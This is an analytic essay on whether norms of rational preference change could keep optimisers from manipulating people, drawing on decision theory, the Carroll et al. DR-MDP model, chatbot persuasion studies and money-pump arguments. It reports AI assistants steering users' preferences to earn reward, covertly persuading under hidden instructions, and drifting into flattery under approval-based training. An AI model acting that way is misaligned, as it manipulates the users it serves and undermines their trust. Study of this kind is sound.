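# Rational constraints on preference change as a guard against manipulation

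## Preference change and what a guard against manipulation would have to do

Preference change occurs when a person comes to rank things differently. A child who wanted to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer tax accountancy, and a listener who found jazz tiresome at twenty may love it at forty. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study how this happens. Decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose given one's desires and beliefs, have also begun to ask whether some ways of changing preferences are more rational than others.

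Rational constraints on preference change are of interest partly as a defense against manipulation. Anyone whose job is to satisfy a person's preferences can change the world to fit them or get the person to prefer things as they are, which is sometimes easier. Critics have long accused advertisers of changing people's preferences, and software that learns what keeps its users content may learn to do the same without anyone intending it. A rule that distinguished changes a person has reason to accept from changes someone else engineered could help guard against this, but whether any such rule exists is an open question.

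### Preferences, utilities and why theorists hold them fixed

A preference is a mental state that ranks one alternative above another and tends to guide choice. Many economists have instead used the word to describe only patterns of choice. On this "revealed preference" view, preferring tea to coffee just means never choosing coffee when tea is available. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) reject this view in *Preference Change*, a philosophical survey of the subject, because such preferences only redescribe behaviour and cannot explain it. Manipulation gives another reason to reject it. If preferences were only patterns of choice, a hypnotist who changed what someone chooses would by definition have changed what they prefer, and there would be no underlying preference for the hypnotist to have violated.

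Theorists usually ask that preferences be complete (for any two alternatives, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). If preferences meet these and some further conditions, a utility function can represent them. It assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the person wants it, so that U(A) is at least as large as U(B) exactly when the person wants A at least as much as B. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities.

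Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a student deciding whether to apply to a university. She puts the chance of admission at 0.4. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and failing is worth −10 because of the wasted effort, and not applying is worth 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than the 0 she gets from not applying, so she should apply.

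The theory includes rules for revising the 0.4 in that sum in response to evidence, but none for revising the 20 or the −10. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, explain that standard theorists treat preferences as fixed, meaning that the agent never changes her ranking of fully described outcomes, and as exogenous, meaning that the theory doesn't explain where the ranking came from. This assumption is attractively simple, and it has a precedent in David Hume, who held that reason can fault a person's beliefs but not her passions. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, complains that economists still largely ignore preference change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find the same assumption in the usual methods for making AI systems act as people want, and *AI Value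 Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that assistants which personalise themselves take the user's currently inferred preferences as their target.

Hume's position is a problem for anyone hoping to guard against manipulation. If rationality requires only that a person's wants be consistent with one another, a manipulator could replace them all with a new consistent set and the person would still be perfectly rational. Dietrich and List contrast this thin notion of rationality with a thicker one, which they associate with Kant, on which wants themselves can be irrational. A norm of rational preference change would fall somewhere between the two, restricting how a person's wants may change without restricting which wants they may have.

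### Derived and fundamental change

Suppose the student learns that competition is stiffer than she thought and lowers her estimated chance of admission to 0.3. The expected value of applying is now 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so she now prefers not to apply, though she wants a university place as much as ever. This is a derived preference change, which follows from new information while the underlying wants stay the same. Strohmaier and Messerli give a simpler example, in which someone indifferent between two lottery tickets learns that the one in the left hand is the winner and comes to prefer it.

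Now suppose instead that her chances stay at 0.4 but she cares less about university, so that admission is worth 10 instead of 20. Applying is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, so she again throws the form away. An onlooker would see the same behaviour, but this time a fundamental preference has changed, one that is not justified by her other preferences together with her beliefs. The lottery player can say she wants the winning ticket for what the money would buy, but most people, if pressed for long enough, reach something they just like.

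Information can change fundamental preferences as well as derived ones, so fundamental changes need not come from drugs, hormones or age. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who receives a letter saying that someone they love has died, and afterwards has no wish for company. The news caused this fundamental change but did not justify it, because nothing in it shows that parties are a worse means to anything this person wanted. So a guard against manipulation cannot accept every change that began with a true statement. Someone who chose which truths to tell, and when, could change a person's fundamental preferences without lying.

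Not everyone accepts that fundamental preferences exist. The philosopher Richard Bradley has pointed out that even a taste for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that if every preference rested on another, the chain would either be infinite, which a finite brain could not store, or loop back on itself, which would make the justification circular. The argument against loops is the weaker part, since some philosophers think attitudes can support one another in a web. But even in a web, a change can start with a shift in either desire or belief, which is enough for the distinction to be useful here.

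### Could all change be derived?

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) posed a more ambitious challenge in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where they proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They wrote that one does not argue about tastes for the same reason that one does not argue about the Rocky Mountains: both will still be there next year.

Their device was to say that people want "commodities", which they produce for themselves out of market goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. An old observation is that the more good music people hear, the more they want. On their account, listening builds skill in appreciating music, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation. This lowers the effective price of appreciation, and the listener buys more of it without any change in the utility function. Heroin works in reverse. Each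 dose of euphoria raises the effective price of later euphoria, and if demand for euphoria is sufficiently insensitive to price, the user takes more and more heroin while enjoying less and less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. In their model, a household obtains g(A) units of some commodity, such as prestige, from each unit of a product, where A is the amount of advertising. The effective price of prestige is then the product's price divided by g(A). More advertising raises g(A), so this effective price falls and people buy. They conclude that advertising works by changing prices, without changing tastes.

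If they were right, guarding against manipulation would be much easier, because it would mean monitoring only beliefs and not wants. But their own model does not distinguish lies from honest information, since g(A) rises when the household is made to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more prestige per unit.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the model is true, even if it can be constructed. Stigler and Becker defended their thesis as useful and said it could not be proved directly. With enough hidden commodities, one can fit a stable utility function to a great deal of behaviour, but many incompatible models will fit the same behaviour. Heroin acts on the nervous system, so if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if the drug changed none of them. In *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley replied that the hidden shifts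 in belief needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the shifts in taste they replace.

Dietrich and List add two formal objections to redescribing every preference change as a response to new information. The person must already have assigned some probability to every relevant outcome, so she can never encounter a possibility she had not considered. She must also be consistent over time, which rules out the recovering alcoholic who stays out of the bar because he foresees what he will want once inside. Stigler and Becker's method is still useful as a check. Some apparent changes of taste, especially in fashion, probably are changes in what people know about how to stand out, though it seems very unlikely that all of them are.

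### Changing, persuading and manipulating

Preferences change for all sorts of reasons, many of which involve no other person. Persuasion is a narrower case, in which one person offers another reasons and the other is free to weigh them. Manipulation is harder to define. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) rightly distinguish it from preference change in general and from permissible preference change, but they do not say where the boundaries are.

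Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion, and sorts theories of it into three main families. Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, often by staying hidden. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs works on the feelings without obviously manipulating anyone. Others say that manipulation is trickery, which fits Iago but not a teenager's friends openly pressing him to smoke. A third group says that it is pressure short of coercion, though most of them offer this as an account of only some manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation.

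Inspecting what the influencer said will not settle whether the influence was manipulative. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true and report the same fact, but there is some evidence that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. Stigler and Becker remarked that any difference between persuasive and informative advertising must lie in purpose or effect, since an accurate statement ("I offer you this genuine $1 bill for 10 cents") can be as persuasive as any other. One can test a proposed guard without a finished definition of manipulation, because there are enough cases on which nearly everyone agrees.

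People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how their preferences should be allowed to change. For example, a smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes, but may also not want anyone to cure her of that desire by hypnosis.

### What a guard has to do

An optimiser is any agent or system that searches for the actions that score highest on a given target. The target is the quantity it has to maximise, together with any constraints on how it may do so. An optimiser need not be a computer or wish anyone harm.

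An adviser that aims to raise the student's expected satisfaction with how the application turns out could help with her essay. If this raised her chance of admission from 0.4 to 0.5, her expected score would rise from 2 to 5. The adviser could instead get her to stop minding rejection, so that failure is worth 0 to her instead of −10. Her expected score would then be 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8. (The comparison assumes that her numbers before and after the change are on the same scale, which is not a trivial assumption.) A wise friend might teach her to take rejection lightly, and someone else might wear down her confidence until she stopped hoping for much, but the score would be 8 in both cases.

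Suppose the adviser's designers see the danger and add a constraint: no false statements. If the adviser can still wear her down with well-chosen true ones, the target remains exploitable. A target is exploitable, in general, when the optimiser can raise its score by changing a person in ways that the constraint's authors meant to exclude. The question is then whether norms of rational preference change, or the person's own meta-preferences, can supply a constraint that leaves no such opening. A successful guard would meet three requirements:

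1. It excludes manipulation, at least in the cases that almost any account of manipulation would count.
2. It allows learning and growth, including growth that alters fundamental preferences.
3. The optimiser cannot move it. Whatever the guard consults, be it a belief, a record or the person's approval, has to lie beyond the reach of the actions under judgement.

Philosophers writing about rational preference change have seldom had to worry about the last of these, because they mostly had in mind a person reflecting on her own life, with nobody looking for loopholes.

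The simplest guard is a ban on changing preferences at all. Taken literally, it forbids telling the lottery player which ticket won. Limiting the ban to fundamental preferences would allow this, but would still forbid a teacher from bringing a pupil to love mathematics for its own sake. An optimiser that deals with people at any length also could not comply. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that preferences shift with age, context and the questions used to elicit them, and call preventing all influence "an implausible goal".

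A designer might try to get round this by holding the optimiser to a snapshot of what the person wanted at the outset, but that would make permanent whatever was accidental in those preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked some 400 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When shown the same pair again, participants changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have settled on a simpler way of deciding, while others seemed merely erratic, and a snapshot treats the two alike. A snapshot can also do harm, as with a therapy chatbot Carroll and colleagues describe, which keeps reinforcing the unhealthy thought patterns its user endorsed at the start, though he would have come to question them.

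The opposite guard accepts every change and serves whatever preferences the person now has. Influence is unavoidable, but that does not justify this guard, because a particular influence can still be objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a packed subway car. Every passenger is bound to bump into others, but a man on his way to a job interview still may not bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

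Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which a guard that accepts every preference change fails. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than encouraging her to keep going. It soothes her worries, and she goes back to eating badly and is truly satisfied. Alice might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request, but the guard ignores that objection and counts the assistant as having served her well.

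## Why an optimiser gains by changing the preferences it serves

Alice's assistant failed her because its training scored it by her later satisfaction, and it could affect what would satisfy her. Carroll and colleagues modelled such situations mathematically and used the model to compare ways of scoring an AI system. Some of these would have kept the assistant to Alice's original request, but every obvious one rewards unwelcome influence in at least one case.

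### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe learning from reward with a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, an agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns the step a number. The agent searches for a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon, H.

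The dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, includes a person whose evaluations can change. Besides states S and actions A, it has a set Θ of conditions the person can be in, with a separate reward function Rθ for each condition θ. Its transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state s′ and the person's next condition θ′. Because θ′ depends on the action a, the agent's action can affect which reward function the person has next.

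A condition θ can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, since current techniques for learning what people want capture all three together. The model therefore does not distinguish derived changes in preference from fundamental ones. A man who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another might count as having a new reward function, which Carroll and colleagues admit is debatable.

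Each reward function can evaluate any step, including steps at which the person is in a different condition. So people can have one view now about what should happen to them after they change, and a different view once they have changed. If one policy π maximises the expected value of the total reward Σ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for every condition θ the person could reach, the designer can choose that policy. If no such policy exists, the process is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which condition's evaluations count.

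The natural way to treat θ as part of the state, with a single reward function that takes it as an input, is to evaluate each step by the person's condition at that step. Doing so still involves deciding whose evaluations count, and this choice is not obviously a good one.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values a step at 10 if the system does nothing and at −100 if it shows him the theories. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. He then values seeing more of them at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original preferences.

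The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he had become a believer, whereas the converted Bob would want it always to show him the material, even if he had stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. This is the real-time objective, the sum of Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t. It sounds reasonable because the Bob who lives through each moment judges it. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing the theories at every step loses 100 at the first step, when Bob still has his original preferences, and earns 100 at each of the other H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200.

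With a horizon of one step, converting Bob scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. With two steps, the scores are 0 and 20, so doing nothing is still better. With three steps, they are 100 and 30, and converting him is optimal at this and every longer horizon. With ten steps, they are 800 and 100. Recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have roughly the same objective, because a click records what the user wants at the moment of clicking.

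No single number for the first step would protect Bob over every horizon. A defender of the real-time objective could say that if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have given that step something much worse than −100. Anything below −800 would protect him over ten steps, but he would need a lower number for every longer horizon. The converted Bob could also raise his own 100, and the original Bob would then have to go lower again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the escalation never ends. They also note that adding the two sets of numbers assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute.

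Another of their examples makes it clearer how much depends on that assumption. A person normally rates a step at 5 if the system does nothing and at 0 if it influences them. Once influenced, they rate the same options at 25 and 20, until a step at which the system does nothing returns them to normal. They would rather the system did nothing in either condition, so the case is not ambiguous. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing throughout gives a total of 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last gives 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

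The second reward function here is the first with 20 added to every reward. Adding a constant doesn't change any choice, so by the usual standards of utility theory the person's preferences have not changed. The optimiser has only made the person score every outcome higher, and it gains by doing this instead of what they want in both conditions.

### Letting the last or the first self decide

People are often better at judging an experience in retrospect, so a designer might have the person score everything at the end. Under this final-reward objective, the optimiser needs fewer than three steps to gain from converting Bob. If it shows him the theories once, he is a believer by the time he scores that step, and he gives it 100. If it does nothing, he gives 10. The −100 is no longer counted, because Bob would have given it only before his conversion.

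Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, resembles this objective. Raters compare a model's answers after reading them, so an answer can score well by influencing the rater, for example through flattery, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

The opposite choice is to have the optimiser score outcomes by the starting preferences. This initial-reward objective protects the original Bob, who would score ten steps of conversion at −1,000. But if the designers first measure Bob's preferences when he is already a believer, the best policy is to keep him one. If he reverted by chance, the system would convert him again over his objections. Periodically remeasuring his preferences would not necessarily help, because if the system has kept him converted, he will still say he wants more.

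An optimiser can change people's preferences without talking to them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a human player in *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. The player starts out enjoying only the delivery of finished soups, but doing any task makes them like it more. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. With real-time scoring, the robot can gain by blocking the way to the plates until the player gives up and carries onions. With initial scoring, the robot may instead stop the player from picking up an onion, even when the onion would help win the game, because a player who came to like handling onions would deliver fewer plates.

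### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

Under initial scoring, an optimiser can have a reason to create new preferences even though it gets no credit for satisfying them. A case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he was living it. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If the assistant optimises Derek's initial reward function, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the process lasts. Once he is a poet, Derek values each step at −10, but the assistant doesn't count this later evaluation. The same policy would be optimal if the −10 were any lower number.

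The assistant gains nothing from Derek's aversion itself, but brings it about because it comes with the outcome that his initial preferences rank highest. Holding the assistant to a person's initial preferences removes the reward for changing them only when the changes are unconnected to getting what the person first wanted. The two are often connected. For example, people who want to go to medical school or have children are changed by doing so.

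Not everyone will think the assistant wronged Derek by getting him started. He knew the life would not make him happy and wanted it anyway, and people are entitled to care about things other than their own happiness. It is harder to defend the assistant's endless encouragement after he has come to loathe what he is doing.

Final scoring also gives a strange result in this case. The optimal policy keeps Derek at his poetry until the last step and then leaves him alone. Presumably this is because he then goes back to longing to be a poet, and final scoring applies that preference to the whole history.

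Another option is the myopic objective, under which the optimiser considers only the current step and scores it by the person's current condition. The table compares the optimal policies that Carroll and colleagues give for the two men, each starting in his original condition.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Convert him, if the horizon is three steps or more | Leave him alone |
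| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Myopic | The person at that step, with no regard to later steps | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |

Real-time scoring gives the right result for Derek but the wrong one for Bob, and initial scoring does the opposite. Carroll and colleagues also consider objectives based on how the person would have developed without the system, but these have problems too.

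### Longer and shorter horizons

Real-time scoring began to favour Bob's conversion only at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that generalises this result. It covers processes with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and exactly two reward functions, the original θ₀ and a changed θ₁. The agent can bring about θ₁ only by taking a particular influencing action in a state it can reach, and the person never changes back.

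Let r̄(π, s, θ) stand for the long-run average reward per step when the agent follows policy π from state s with the person in condition θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) × (total real-time reward over the first h steps)

Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state just after the influencing action. Theorem 1 states that if there is some policy π for which

r̄(π, s*, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

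where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person and ε is a positive number, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy under real-time scoring influences the person. In other words, if the optimiser can eventually satisfy the changed person better, step for step, than it could ever satisfy the unchanged one, then with enough time ahead it will do best to make the change.

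The proof relies on the optimiser needing only a fixed number of steps, taken once, to reach the influencing action. However much reward it loses in those steps, their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The advantage afterwards keeps accumulating and, over a long enough horizon of h steps, exceeds εh. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he recovers when left alone, but the same reasoning applies, since the converted Bob yields a reward of 100 a step and the original Bob only 10.

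A change need not be bad to satisfy the condition. A teacher who brings a pupil to love mathematics could satisfy it, and Carroll and colleagues observe that exactly the same numbers as in Bob's case would fit an app that nudges a tired woman off the couch to exercise. The theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for influence, and it leaves the required length of the horizon unspecified.

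Keeping horizons short prevents some forms of influence but not all. An optimiser that looks two steps ahead will leave Bob alone, and one that looks N steps ahead cannot discover a form of influence that takes longer than N steps to carry out. But an optimiser with the myopic objective, which has the shortest possible horizon, still turns Derek into a poet.

An optimiser with a short horizon can also miss the harmful effects of its influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader distrustful later. An optimiser that looks only one step ahead counts just the click, so it will serve clickbait to every reader who still trusts it. An optimiser with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also discover that it can make people addicted.

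There may also be no single horizon length that separates the cases where influence is optimal from those where it is not. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, then 8, and so on downwards. With a horizon of one step, the optimiser cannot change the person, and with a horizon of two to five, it does not gain by doing so. Influence becomes optimal at six steps and stops being optimal at sixteen. In another example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

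It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is in effect optimising. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by how much viewing it predicted for the whole session. Such a system picks one item at a time, but its predictions depend on what viewers do after the current video, including how they respond to its later recommendations. If engineers repeatedly retrain it on the results of its own choices, then under idealised conditions it converges on the policy that a long-horizon optimiser would find.

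### Can a chatbot change what people value?

The argument so far has assumed that the system can act in some way that changes people. Experiments have now tested whether conversation with an AI system can do this.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people (average age about 23) at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. One chatbot discussed four of the behaviours and tried to change the ratings. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all eight again about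 two weeks later.

The persuasive chatbot was told to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was also told never to reveal which way it was pushing.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. The average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67 when it argued for strictness, though this comparison included only 26 participants. Ratings barely changed after the harmless chats. Judgements of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved shifted less consistently, and the overall effect on them had disappeared by the follow-up.

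Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that the influence went unnoticed. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still like it.

A more serious worry is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because the first was extreme partly by chance. This regression to the mean would move the ratings in the same direction as the chatbot did. The comparison with the harmless chats does not rule it out by itself, because those ratings averaged about 5.5 and so had little room to regress.

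Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the comparison ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group moved much during the five minutes of harmless chat, while the ratings the chatbot was trying to shift did move. This is a good answer for the immediate effect.

The evidence for the "lasting changes" in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence that the conversations had any effect. By the two-week follow-up, comparison ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, as regression to the mean would predict. Ratings in the persuaded group stayed where the conversation had left them, which the researchers take as a sign of lasting persuasion. But both groups had come down by the end, so part of the apparent persistence could be regression. For ratings that started low, the corresponding test found no significant difference.

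The study also cannot separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about a case for five minutes, because nobody discussed the case in the comparison rounds. It is unclear, too, whether the chatbot manipulated people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by whether it involves deception. This chatbot mostly gave reasons, such as foreseeable harm, the wrongdoer's motives, and whether anyone could undo the damage. But it was instructed to choose them according to which way the rating had to go. It would have argued for strictness with one participant and for leniency with another about the same manager, so the side it took did not depend on how wrong the manager had been.

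### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in laboratory studies sit through the conversation because that is their task. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a full chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for another eight weeks.

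One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

The one open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert persuasion. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would be about 21 percentage points and about 1 percentage point. The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation, when it was probably largest.

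The covert chatbot had little effect partly because it seldom got a chance to make its argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never met the subject, even after the researchers added features to the service to bring up economic topics. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because even among users who did get the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. The argument was also weak because it was made in passing, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, against 212 in the open one.

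Users with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that wants to retain its users therefore takes a loss before it gets any benefit from influencing them, just as the system loses 100 points on Bob's first step.

These results suggest that secretly steering a whole population with a hidden instruction is harder than many people feared, at least for now. They are less reassuring about conversations people choose to have. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money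 to Save the Children. Much of the advantage seems to have come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length.

People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant argued with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in trying to change a position they took to be fixed.

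Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that none of this laboratory persuasiveness has appeared outside the lab. That fits the covert experiment well if the difficulty is getting people to have the conversation. It would be less comforting for someone like Alice, who raises the subject herself and discusses it with her assistant for months.

Velez and colleagues also tested a fixed, deliberately restrained instruction. They did not train their chatbot on whether it was succeeding, so it could not learn which arguments worked on which users. A DR-MDP optimiser would have that feedback. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises a large study of political persuasion, which found that the most persuasive arguments AI models made tended to be the least accurate. A system that searched for whatever changed minds could therefore become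 less accurate without anyone telling it to lie.

### Training on users' approval

There is less evidence about systems that learn to influence people because their training rewards it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that language models become misaligned when they compete for audiences, meaning that they behave in ways their designers don't want.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a more detailed account from developers with a commercial reason to get this right, describes how they repeatedly retrained chatbots to make them more engaging. They built models to predict from a conversation whether the user would continue it and whether the user would give a reply a thumbs-up. Both predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, so they looked like suitable training targets.

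In practice the developers judged both unfit for direct optimisation. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question and gave it once they had a concrete answer, so the signal favoured long replies over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people thank and compliment each other, so the signal favoured flattery. The developers recognised this as the fault OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, which had become sycophantic, or too eager to please.

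Flattery can earn a thumbs-up without changing anybody's preferences. The developers' finding is closer to the example of the generous marker, in which the score rises although the person wants the same things as before. It does show that a signal can match good service while nobody optimises it, then stop matching it under training. The developers responded by using the two predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. This should weaken the pull towards flattery but won't remove it, because picking the reply with the best score is also a mild form of optimisation.

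## Coherence over time and money pumps against changing preferences

In the DR-MDP, a person's reward function can change in any way. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and recovers, and the model has no standard by which either change is a mistake. If rationality ruled out some changes, designers could forbid an optimiser to cause them. This would require a diachronic norm, a rational requirement on how attitudes at different times fit together. The strictest such norm would be that rational people never change their fundamental preferences.

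The main argument for such a strict norm is that people whose preferences change can end up paying for nothing. It adapts an older argument about people whose preferences are circular at a single time.

### The dean and the three contracts

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because the pay is much higher. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because the title is better and the pay only slightly lower, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason.

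The dean lets her swap contracts, taking a $20 bribe each time. She swaps full for assistant, assistant for associate, and associate for full. She now has her original contract back, is $60 poorer, and would make the same trades again. This is a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss.

Gustafsson concludes that circular preferences are irrational. Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet, so it doesn't matter that few deans behave like this. Philosophers have used similar arguments about beliefs, for example to defend the reflection principle, which requires one's present attitudes to equal the expected value of one's future attitudes.

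### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

A person's preferences can change without ever being circular. Ruth, for example, has a ticket for next year's opera season. In January she values that ticket at $80 and a ticket for the jazz season at $100. By June her tastes will have reversed, and she will value the opera ticket at $100 and the jazz ticket at $80. A dealer charges $15 to exchange either ticket for the other.

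In January, swapping gets her $100 − $15 = $85 of value, which is more than the $80 she has. In June, swapping back also gets her $85 in place of $80. She ends up with her original ticket and $30 less. In both months, she would have preferred the ticket and the $30 to the ticket alone.

It matters that neither season has started, because if Ruth had spent the spring at jazz concerts, she would have got something for her money. Likewise, someone who pays to join a gym and later pays to leave gets to use the gym in between.

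The argument against changing preferences then goes as follows:

1. Because her preferences will change, Ruth accepts the January swap and then the June swap.
2. Accepting both leaves her worse off by her January preferences and by her June preferences.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. If a pattern of preferences leads to irrational conduct in any possible situation, the pattern is itself irrational.
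5. So it is irrational to have preferences that change as Ruth's do.

The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to opera or jazz, so it would imply that any reversal of a fundamental preference is irrational. That includes the change in a listener who finds jazz tiresome at twenty and loves it at forty, which is a good reason to suspect one of the premises.

### Seeing the second trade coming

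The first premise fails if Ruth thinks ahead. She can work out in January what she would do in June and choose accordingly, which decision theorists call backward induction or sophisticated choice. Robert Strotz described this method in the 1950s and Peter Hammond developed it in the 1970s. If Ruth buys the jazz ticket in January, she will pay to get rid of it in June. She would then end up with the opera ticket anyway, but with $30 less, so she refuses the dealer's offer.

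If Ruth doesn't know that her tastes will change, she can't protect herself like this. But then the dealer knows something she doesn't, and Gustafsson accepts that losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. Ruth still loses her money, though, and an optimiser with data on how millions of people's tastes develop may well be the better-informed party.

Foresight also defeats the dean's original scheme. If the academic knows that he will offer three swaps, she pays one bribe, takes the assistant professorship and stops. But other schemes can still exploit her circular preferences. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes one that relies on a persistent exploiter, and Gustafsson has a neater one in which the victim pays at the start.

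In this version, the dean first asks for $20 to leave her full professorship alone. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses again, for the assistant professorship. Accepting any offer ends the matter. Working backwards, she would accept the last offer, because she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The middle offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and she would choose the associate. So at the start she is choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship, and she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

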